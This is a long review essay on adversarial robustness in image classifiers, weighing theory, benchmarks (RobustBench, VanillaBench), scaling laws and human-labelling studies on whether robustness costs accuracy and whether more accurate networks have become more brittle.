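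"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" assumes that ImageNet, with its 14 million images, has an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. On that assumption, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust ImageNet networks of 2021 had. The paper suggests that good robust models may not have existed yet simply because networks were too small. But it also cites an estimate that ImageNet has only about 40 effective dimensions, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, within the range of sizes it gives for networks at the time. Until someone measures the relevant dimension, we can't use the law to tell whether networks were too small.

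The law also doesn't apply if training stops once the model fits the data as well as it can without memorising noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping did improve robustness. Similarly, Nakkiran's network for telling black images from white ones became brittle only as it fitted mislabelled images. Training a large network and then compressing what it has learned into a small one doesn't help, because the small network is subject to almost the same limit.

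A high Lipschitz constant isn't proof of brittleness either. It is a maximum over all possible inputs, so it might be reached only where no image ever occurs. Multiplying every score by ten also raises L tenfold without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring the average distance from an input to the nearest change of label. It proves that if a classifier fits noisy labels with p parameters, this distance is at most of order √(p/nd). With as many parameters as examples, the average input of CIFAR-10's size would be at most about 1/55 of its own length from a change of label, again ignoring constants.

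Their result makes the law more relevant to classifiers, but it still relies on the assumption about concentration. In a test with artificial data, the benefit of larger networks weakened when the data were less concentrated. They also trained networks of increasing width on digits and on CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of the training labels. The average distance an input had to move before the predicted label changed grew with width. The fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 correctly classified only about half of the test photographs, so this is weak evidence about good image classifiers. Whether enough parameters would also guarantee robustness remains open.

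*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open. Their proof requires weights of limited size, and they show that without this limit the law can fail for three-layer networks.

### Robustness and complexity

Size can matter even when labels are free of noise, because a simple classifier may be unable to represent a robust boundary. In separate work from 2019, Nakkiran constructed a problem for which, as Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, restate it, every linear classifier satisfies

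$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \;\ge\; 1$$

for some positive number γ. As the clean error of a linear classifier approaches zero, its robust error must approach 100%. Nakkiran's explanation was that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could be both accurate and robust. The second model of Schmidt and colleagues shows the same pattern, since no linear classifier withstands more than a small budget there, while rounding withstands any budget below 1.

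Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains what happens in practice. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit random labels, so they should be able to represent a robust boundary if one exists. But Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that, although a moderately large network can fit well-separated training data robustly, robustness on new inputs can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This can happen even when a flat boundary separates the two categories, which makes ordinary learning easy. If the inputs vary in only a few dimensions, a network whose size is exponential in that smaller number is enough.

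### Computing time

Adversarial training multiplies training time by a roughly fixed factor. Schmidt and colleagues used ten PGD steps per batch on CIFAR-10. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training takes around eleven times as long, which is slow but feasible.

Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn showed in 2019 that the cost can be far worse. They proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. They then constructed a task with these properties:

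- A robust classifier exists, and a few examples contain enough information to identify it.
- A simple linear classifier, which is easy to learn, is accurate on ordinary inputs but brittle.
- No efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can learn a robust classifier.

The algorithms in question, called statistical-query algorithms, learn only from averages over the data, which is roughly how most standard training methods work. On this task, any such algorithm that learns in a reasonable time will be brittle, however much data it has. But the task is artificial, and its designers deliberately made the robust pattern hard to find. Nobody has shown that robust patterns are similarly hard to find in photographs, and the digit classifiers that reached about 90% robust accuracy show that they can be found in at least one real image task.

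### Which costs shrink with scale?

More data doesn't always narrow the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove for models like those of Schmidt and colleagues that, as data grows, the gap can widen before it begins to shrink. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can raise the robust model's own clean accuracy, lower it, or alternately raise and lower it.

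The attacker's strength determines whether more data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. If the attacker can change an input enough to alter its true category, the conflict remains even with unlimited data, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. If the attacker can make only smaller changes, the gap may grow at first as data is added but eventually disappears. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as they added labelled photographs, as expected for a weak attacker.

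Morris and colleagues prove a limit on how much clean accuracy a classifier can lose by being made robust when both data and the classifier's flexibility are unlimited. They consider two overlapping categories, so the boundary with the best clean accuracy runs through the points where both are equally likely. The best boundary under an attack of size ε lies within a distance of order ε from it if the original boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. The loss therefore shrinks as ε does. The guarantee is loose for images, however, because the constant in front of ε can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

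How far a decision boundary moves doesn't by itself determine how much accuracy is lost. In the one-dimensional example based on the work of Dobriban and colleagues, the boundary moved by 1.1, but clean accuracy fell by less than two points because few inputs lay between its old and new positions.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data. The number of examples that guarantees the result grows like 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, a budget ε of 0.1 and a power of twice the dimension, this comes to 10⁴⁰ examples. That is enough to put an example in almost every tiny region of the space, and a learner that exploits regularities in images might need far fewer. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that the trade-off disappears with a realistic amount of data, but it doesn't show that robust learning is hopeless either.

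Developers can meet the data and model-size requirements that Schmidt and colleagues and Bubeck and Sellke derived. A factor of √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 390 for ImageNet, and 154 million parameters is a moderate size for a network in 2026. Data and parameters do have to grow together, since memorising the labels of ten times as many photographs takes ten times as many parameters at the same smoothness. But if these were the only requirements, brittleness would be temporary.

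Even though a robust classifier exists, brittleness could be permanent in practice if the data, model size or computation needed for robustness grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which images really vary. If a network had to double in size with every dimension, 20 dimensions would require a factor of about a million, while 3,072 would require a number with 925 digits. The theorems don't determine which of these cases applies to photographs. If the requirements are moderate, robust models should keep catching up with ordinary ones as data and networks grow, but if they are exponential in a large number of dimensions, progress should stall well before robust models catch up.

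## How much accuracy do robust models give up, and is the gap closing?

The fourth premise of the price argument says that a classifier loses accuracy when it gives up faint patterns. Robust accuracy alone can't show how large the loss is, because it mixes two kinds of failure. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them:

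$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that a network gets wrong, or 100% minus its clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness has a natural error of 5.2% and a boundary error of 94.8%. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 6.4% and its boundary error is 18.3%. If the fourth premise is true, lowering the boundary error should raise the natural error.

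### Setting the balance

Zhang and colleagues turned the equation into a training method called TRADES, which gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\;\Big[\, L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\,\le\,\varepsilon} L(f(x),\, f(x')) \,\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. For the second, an attacker finds the permitted change to the image that moves the output furthest from f(x), and training adjusts the network to shrink that difference. A larger β puts more emphasis on keeping answers stable and less on getting them right. The second term needs no correct labels, like the instability that Zhai and colleagues measured. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has no β because it uses only the loss on the attacked image.

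Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks with different values of β. They measured robustness with PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracy. The perturbation budgets were about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for handwritten digits.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Digits, clean | Digits, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
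| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on the task, and on CIFAR-10 each added point of robust accuracy takes away more clean accuracy as a network becomes more robust.

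β can only choose among the compromises that the data allow. In a toy example in the same paper, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. An attacker who can move a number by ε can always carry it into a neighbouring interval with the other label. The perfect classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. As in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacked input really does look like a member of the other category.

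### What 186 robust models lose

Papers on robust networks usually don't report how accurate an ordinary network of the same design would be. VanillaBench, a July 2026 preprint, provides this figure for all 186 adversarially trained models that Bunzel found on RobustBench. It covers CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories.

| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against a matched ordinary network | Same, exact matches only | Mean loss against the best ordinary network |
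|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

Bunzel counts only two robust models that are more accurate than their matched baselines, each by 0.4 points, but also describes a third that is 0.17 points ahead. Only one of these, an ImageNet model, has a baseline of exactly the same design.

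VanillaBench has a single author, and 94 of its 184 matches are approximate. For example, it compares WideResNet-70-16, a large network that robustness researchers often use, with a smaller relative, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the larger one. Some figure captions contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables list models above 93%. The numbers here come from the tables.

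The 17.5-point loss on CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The top model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated loss of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. Bunzel uses that figure for the same substitute network on CIFAR-10, whereas the main CIFAR-100 baselines are about 73% and 81%. The exact matches, with a mean loss of 14.0 points, are a better guide, but there are only ten.

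Other choices make the loss look too small. The ImageNet baselines use the networks' original training recipes, although better ones exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were trained on extra data, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra photographs improve ordinary networks too. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the loss than on its existence, since the mean change in accuracy is negative in every setting and against every baseline.

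This supports the fourth premise as a description of existing models, but the most robust models are also more accurate than average. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at the ℓ∞ budget have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. The same is true of the top ten on CIFAR-100 (74.9% against 66.6%) and ImageNet (77.9% against 73.1%). Better data and larger networks improve both robustness and accuracy, so the conflict between them is easiest to see when data and network size stay fixed, as in the TRADES experiment.

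### Has the loss been shrinking?

The most robust model in each setting comes from MeanSparse (Amini et al., 2024), a method that takes a network already trained to be robust and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their averages.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
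| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard's record has stood for about two years. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

The accuracy that robust models give up had been shrinking up to 2024. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary network improved only from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period, so the gap fell from 25 points to 14. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12 points in 2019 to 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024. These averages depend on which models researchers submitted each year, so the small rise in 2024 is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

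The gap narrowed partly because ordinary networks had little room left to improve. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy was 99.37% in 2019 and has been 99.5% since 2020, so any progress on robust models narrows the gap. On a harder task where ordinary networks were still improving quickly, robust models could improve and still fall further behind.

The size of the remaining gap depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The best robust network now misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy is within two points of the 95.29% that Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network reached in 2019, but its error rate is about thirteen times that of the best ordinary network.

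### What scale can buy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used scaling laws to study whether more data and larger networks would close the gap. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers already used such laws to plan language models. Bartoldson and colleagues describe theirs as the first for adversarial training, though a smaller study appeared at about the same time.

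They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has far too few training photographs for this, so they used image generators to produce similar pictures. They ran the generators at seven levels of quality, because poor images teach a network less. Every network trained with TRADES at β = 5 against a ten-step PGD attack. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

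$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where L is the loss on test images, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are positive constants that the fit determines. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and it is higher when the images are poorer.

According to the law, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. Bartoldson and colleagues gave a network with 79 million parameters the same computing budget and more images, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. With a larger budget and 500 million training samples, their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The MeanSparse network that now leads the CIFAR-10 ranking has the same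 design as their best network, and it gained about 1.6 points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Progress of this kind takes a lot of computation. Training the best robust network, which only sorts tiny photographs into ten categories, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use, training Llama 7B, a language model from Meta, took about 4 × 10²², at most about forty times as many.

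Further gains would take far more computation. The fitted law predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a billion times what their best network needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They conclude that real progress needs better algorithms and network designs.

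The direction of this forecast is more trustworthy than its numbers, because it extends the trend about nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and assumes that networks and training methods stay the same. The ceiling also depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler law, with no floor on the loss, to one generator's images, and it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. Their two formulas with a floor put the lowest possible loss for those images at about 0.55. The data don't clearly show that a floor exists, but all three laws predict diminishing returns from scale.

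The theorems on data and model size left open whether robust models would keep catching up or stall. On this evidence they keep improving, but too slowly for scale alone to bring them to human performance at a realistic cost.

### When the attack changes the answer

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. AutoAttack had defeated their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, labelled the attacked versions of those images. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

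On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. The human figure near 90% comes from assuming that they would also have been right on the other 7,371 images, where the network withstood the attack. That would make their accuracy on the whole test set 90.46%. This figure measures how well people read images designed to fool a network, and attacks aimed at people might lower it further.

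Three or four of the missing ten points are probably ordinary mistakes on tiny, blurry photographs and have nothing to do with the attack. The people's accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the image now seemed to show something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

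The study is small, and its labellers knew its purpose. The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, since both numbers are uncertain. Still, a perturbation of 8/255 may change what the image shows for perhaps one CIFAR-10 photograph in fourteen, although the standard budgets are supposed to be too small to do this. If so, no classifier can both keep the original label and agree with people on those images. That would rule out perfect robust accuracy in any meaningful sense, though it would leave a lot of room above 75%.

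In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed what happens when designers ignore this problem. They looked for small changes that turn one digit into another without changing the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Researchers wrote a program that took a handwritten digit, found the training image of a different digit that matched it most closely after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like that image. An ℓ∞ limit capped how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of those altered by hand.

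A network tested on the altered digits came with a mathematical proof that it would give the correct original label to at least 87% of test digits, whatever an attacker did within a budget of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96 of the program's 100 altered digits, but it agreed with the people on only 63. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the changes made people see a different digit.

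On digits that the program had successfully changed at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and the adversarially trained one never did. Networks trained against larger budgets agreed with people less often, and the effect appeared even at training budgets below 0.1. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained this way against large budgets still did worse than the ordinary one.

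This failure doesn't show up in clean accuracy because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the altered digits never occur among the test images. A network can therefore rely on crude patterns that are very hard to reverse. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor one in general.

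A budget of 0.4 is about thirteen times the CIFAR-10 budget, but Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people labeling CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier that Yang and colleagues used to prove that accuracy and robustness are compatible gives the same answer under any change smaller than about 27/255. On some images, it would therefore be robust by the benchmark's standard but wrong by a person's. This happens much less often at 8/255, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion still holds for most photographs.

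Simply adjusting the budget does not fix the problem. A budget small enough to preserve every image's true label excludes larger changes that people would ignore, while a larger budget requires the model to keep the same answer for some images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

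### Can a cheaper method keep both?

Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy more than robustness requires. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained CIFAR-10 networks and picked out the training photographs nearest the decision boundary. The networks labelled these correctly, but an attack a tenth of the usual size could change the answer. Weakening the training attacks on these photographs hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other photographs greatly reduced robustness. The full method, which also adds a consistency term to the training loss, reportedly balances clean and robust accuracy better than 14 related methods.

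Another approach is to update fewer of the network's parameters. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 after it had been trained on ImageNet. They found that 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the training loss. Updating only about 5% of the parameters gave robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training, and slightly better in one design. This saves memory but not computation, because training still computes every gradient.

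Setting the same 5% to zero in an adversarially trained network reduced its robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. Robustness may be concentrated in a small part of the network, but the network also uses that part to recognise objects.

MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one without further training. Bunzel reports that it has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at the ℓ∞ budget, about 95.2%, though it is less robust than the MeanSparse network. It also has to run both networks on every image.

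The largest reported reductions in accuracy loss come from work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its users can sort photographs into new categories without retraining it, so a loss of general ability is especially harmful. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which adjusts CLIP's image network so that its output for an attacked photograph stays close to the original model's output for the unaltered one. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains on attacked ImageNet pictures with their category labels. It moved the outputs for unaltered photographs roughly two and a half times as far from the original model's outputs as FARE did.

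Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, moved parts of FARE into ordinary CLIP one at a time to find where FARE's robustness comes from. On a set of photographs in 256 categories, FARE's first layer alone raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%, and adding the first attention block raised it to 80.7%. The first layer had become less sensitive to fine detail, and the attention block, which normally picks out edges and textures, gave nearly the same output for every image. Replacing the deeper layers added little robustness, and on categories outside the training data it reduced both ordinary and robust accuracy.

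The paper's method, R-Adapt, imitates these two changes and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. It blurs the image slightly and mixes a fixed set of numbers into the output of the first attention block. One version takes these numbers from CLIP's response to a plain white picture. Another, R-Adapt+, learns them from 2,000 attacked photographs, whereas FARE used 1.28 million. The table gives averages over 16 image collections, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. APGD-CE is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

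| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, APGD-CE | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| R-Adapt, white picture | 66.2% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

R-Adapt+ reportedly loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13.6 for FARE. Whether it is also more robust depends on the attack. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack in the set, so a model's true score can't be higher than its lowest score against any one of them. R-Adapt+ therefore scores at most 53.5% and FARE at most 52.8%, which is practically a tie.

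There are also signs that the attacks were too weak. APGD-CE is a refined version of PGD and should normally find at least as many errors, but it found fewer against both versions of R-Adapt. TeCoA lost only 1.4 points of accuracy under attack, whereas the most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench loses almost 17 under the same perturbation limit. Results for a defence that relies on blurring need extra caution. Jetley and colleagues shrank photographs to remove fine detail, and this defence looked strong until they designed attacks for the shrunken images.

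Nie and colleagues tested R-Adapt against several standard attacks, but not against one designed specifically for it. If R-Adapt stays robust under such an attack, most of the accuracy that FARE loses is due to FARE's method and not to robustness itself. If it doesn't, R-Adapt is another defence that kept its accuracy only because it was never really robust.

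## Have more capable models become more brittle or less?

Most image networks were not adversarially trained. For more than a decade their designers pursued accuracy and little else, so these networks provide another test of the argument that capability comes with brittleness. If networks become accurate by relying on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, one might expect every gain in accuracy to have made them easier to fool.

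### Eighteen networks in 2018

That is what Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, reported. They compared 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, with accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. They took 1,000 test photographs, left out those that a network already got wrong, and searched for the smallest change that would push each of the others into a randomly chosen wrong category. They then fitted a formula to the results:

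$$\text{smallest change }(\ell_\infty) \;=\; 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(\text{error rate})$$

By this formula, fooling AlexNet, which gets 43% of photographs wrong, takes a change of about 10 steps out of 255. Fooling NASNet, which gets 17% wrong, takes about 3 steps. Each time the error rate halves, the necessary change shrinks by about 5 steps. Su and colleagues suggested that a network has to become more sensitive to tell similar categories apart, such as breeds of dog. But the trend also held when they pushed each photograph towards the category the network considered least likely, which was almost always unrelated to the true one.

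The formula is based on only six of the 18 networks, the ones that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. Only the steepness of a line through such a group is informative, because the line has to slope downwards. If one network were both more accurate and more robust than another, the other would not be in the group.

The other networks don't fit this pattern as well. One small MobileNet was two percentage points more accurate than AlexNet and among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust by the ℓ∞ measure, and they were usually more accurate too. The 152-layer ResNet, for example, is 77.8% accurate, compared with 75.6% for the 50-layer version. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's design matters more than its size. Their transfer tests support this conclusion, since most attacks carried over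 well only to networks of the same family.

The formula also couldn't have held for long, because it reaches zero at 88.2% accuracy, where a network would change its answer even if the image were unaltered.

### Two hundred and eighty-three networks in 2023

Networks have since passed that accuracy, and the trend has reversed. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured 283 networks from the previous decade. Many were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Convolutional networks, the older design, slide small pattern detectors across the image. For one ImageNet photograph from each of 1,000 categories, the researchers searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that altered a network's answer. They call the average size of these changes the network's perturbation tolerance.

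More accurate networks tended to have a higher tolerance. The rank correlation between accuracy and tolerance was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The most accurate network, a very large vision transformer called EVA, classified 89.57% of photographs correctly. It had about the same tolerance as ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training, but was about 22 percentage points more accurate.

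Part of the reversal may come from how each team measured changes to images. If an attacker changes each of n values by the same small amount c, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is c√n, so it grows with image size. EVA takes images 336 pixels wide instead of the usual 224, which makes the norm 1.5 times larger for the same change to each pixel. Linsley and colleagues mention no correction for this. Su and colleagues divided the ℓ2 norm by the number of pixels, but this overcorrects, leaving c/√n and making networks with larger images look more fragile than they are. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because each team also found its trend with the ℓ∞ norm, which doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

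A higher tolerance also doesn't mean that a network resists attack. The attacks by Linsley and colleagues succeeded on every image and every network. If one network's errors lie 0.3 away from its photographs and another's lie 0.9 away, the second has three times the tolerance, but both have a robust accuracy of 0% against a budget of 3. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 withstood 0.78% of ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of only about 1.3/255, and an ordinary AlexNet withstood 2.48%. AlexNet did slightly better, as Su and colleagues would have predicted, but both networks failed against almost every attack.

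The attack also took only three steps at each budget, and a longer one might have found smaller changes to the photographs that still caused errors. This could overstate some networks' robustness more than others'. Adversarial training tends to make a network's loss smoother, so three steps may come close to the best attack on the robust ResNet-50 but fall well short of it on EVA. Linsley and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a slower, stronger attack on 100 networks and 100 images. The two attacks ranked the networks similarly, with a correlation of 0.71, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the whole trend, but individual networks could still change places.

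### What the attacks change

Linsley and colleagues also measured how well the pattern of successful attacks on each network matched the maps in ClickMe. People had made these maps by marking the parts of objects that helped them recognise the objects, such as the faces of animals and the wheels of cars.

As networks became more accurate, attacks on them matched human maps, which show the parts of a picture people use, less closely (rank correlation −0.53). The correlation between attacks and human maps was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, and −0.15 for EVA. Attacks on EVA therefore tended to fall on parts of the picture that people don't use, often the background.

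If an attacker has to distort a monkey's face to fool a network, the distortion may confuse people too, and the network's mistake looks reasonable. A change to the leaves behind the monkey shouldn't matter at all. On this evidence, fooling the most accurate networks takes larger changes, but those changes should be easier to ignore. This may be because backgrounds help predict the category in a photograph collection, so a network trained only for accuracy learns to use them. That explanation would fit the first premise of the price argument, though the patterns involved need not be faint.

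The drift away from human vision also appears without attacks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on three benchmarks, networks at first came to resemble primate vision more closely as they improved. That resemblance has since levelled off, and in some cases declined, as accuracy reached or passed the human level.

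### Teaching a network to look where people look

If accurate networks are fragile partly because they look in the wrong places, one remedy is to train them to look in the right ones. The neural harmonizer, which Fel, Linsley and others introduced in 2022, adds a term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\| P_i(g) - P_i(\phi) \big\| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

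The first term is the usual loss. In the second, g is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer, and φ is the ClickMe map for the same photograph. P blurs and shrinks both maps to several coarser scales, so the network has to match people's general areas of attention as well as the exact pixels. The third term discourages large weights. A larger λ₁ puts more emphasis on matching the ClickMe maps.

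Linsley and colleagues trained 14 networks this way. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69 on their scale, about 60% of the 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. It was also 14 points more accurate, so it avoided most of the accuracy loss. Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network.

Harmonization appeared to reduce accuracy very little. In four versions of one transformer design, raising λ₁ from 1 to 10 increased agreement with the human maps from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.1%. But all 14 harmonized networks were modest by the study's standards, with accuracies between 69.3% and 78.6%, and none had first been trained on a dataset larger than ImageNet, so the results don't show whether the method would work on a network like EVA. The tolerance figures also come from the same three-step attack, and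 a harmonized network might do much worse under AutoAttack.

*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 follow-up by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, again found that tolerance rises with accuracy while the match with human maps falls. Adversarial training and harmonization each improved both, but only the harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy. If their robustness holds up under stronger attacks, it would be evidence against the fourth premise, since they gained it without losing accuracy.

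Resembling people doesn't reliably make a network robust, however. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 144 vision models on 105 tests of their similarity to primate brains and behaviour, and measured their robustness with AutoAttack. Average similarity was only weakly related to robustness, but some individual tests predicted it well, so the kind of similarity seems to matter. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained to match activity in human visual areas became more robust. They also came to prefer coarse patterns, as people do, but this preference didn't explain the gain in robustness.

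Robustness also does not make a network see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. One might choose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. Each classifier predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures where it was one of the two that disagreed, while the majority view of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time.

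The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem, because the average had to be about half. On every picture the two classifiers gave opposite answers, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of them. The experiment could have shown that one classifier agreed with people much more often than the others, but it didn't. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

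### How both trends can be true

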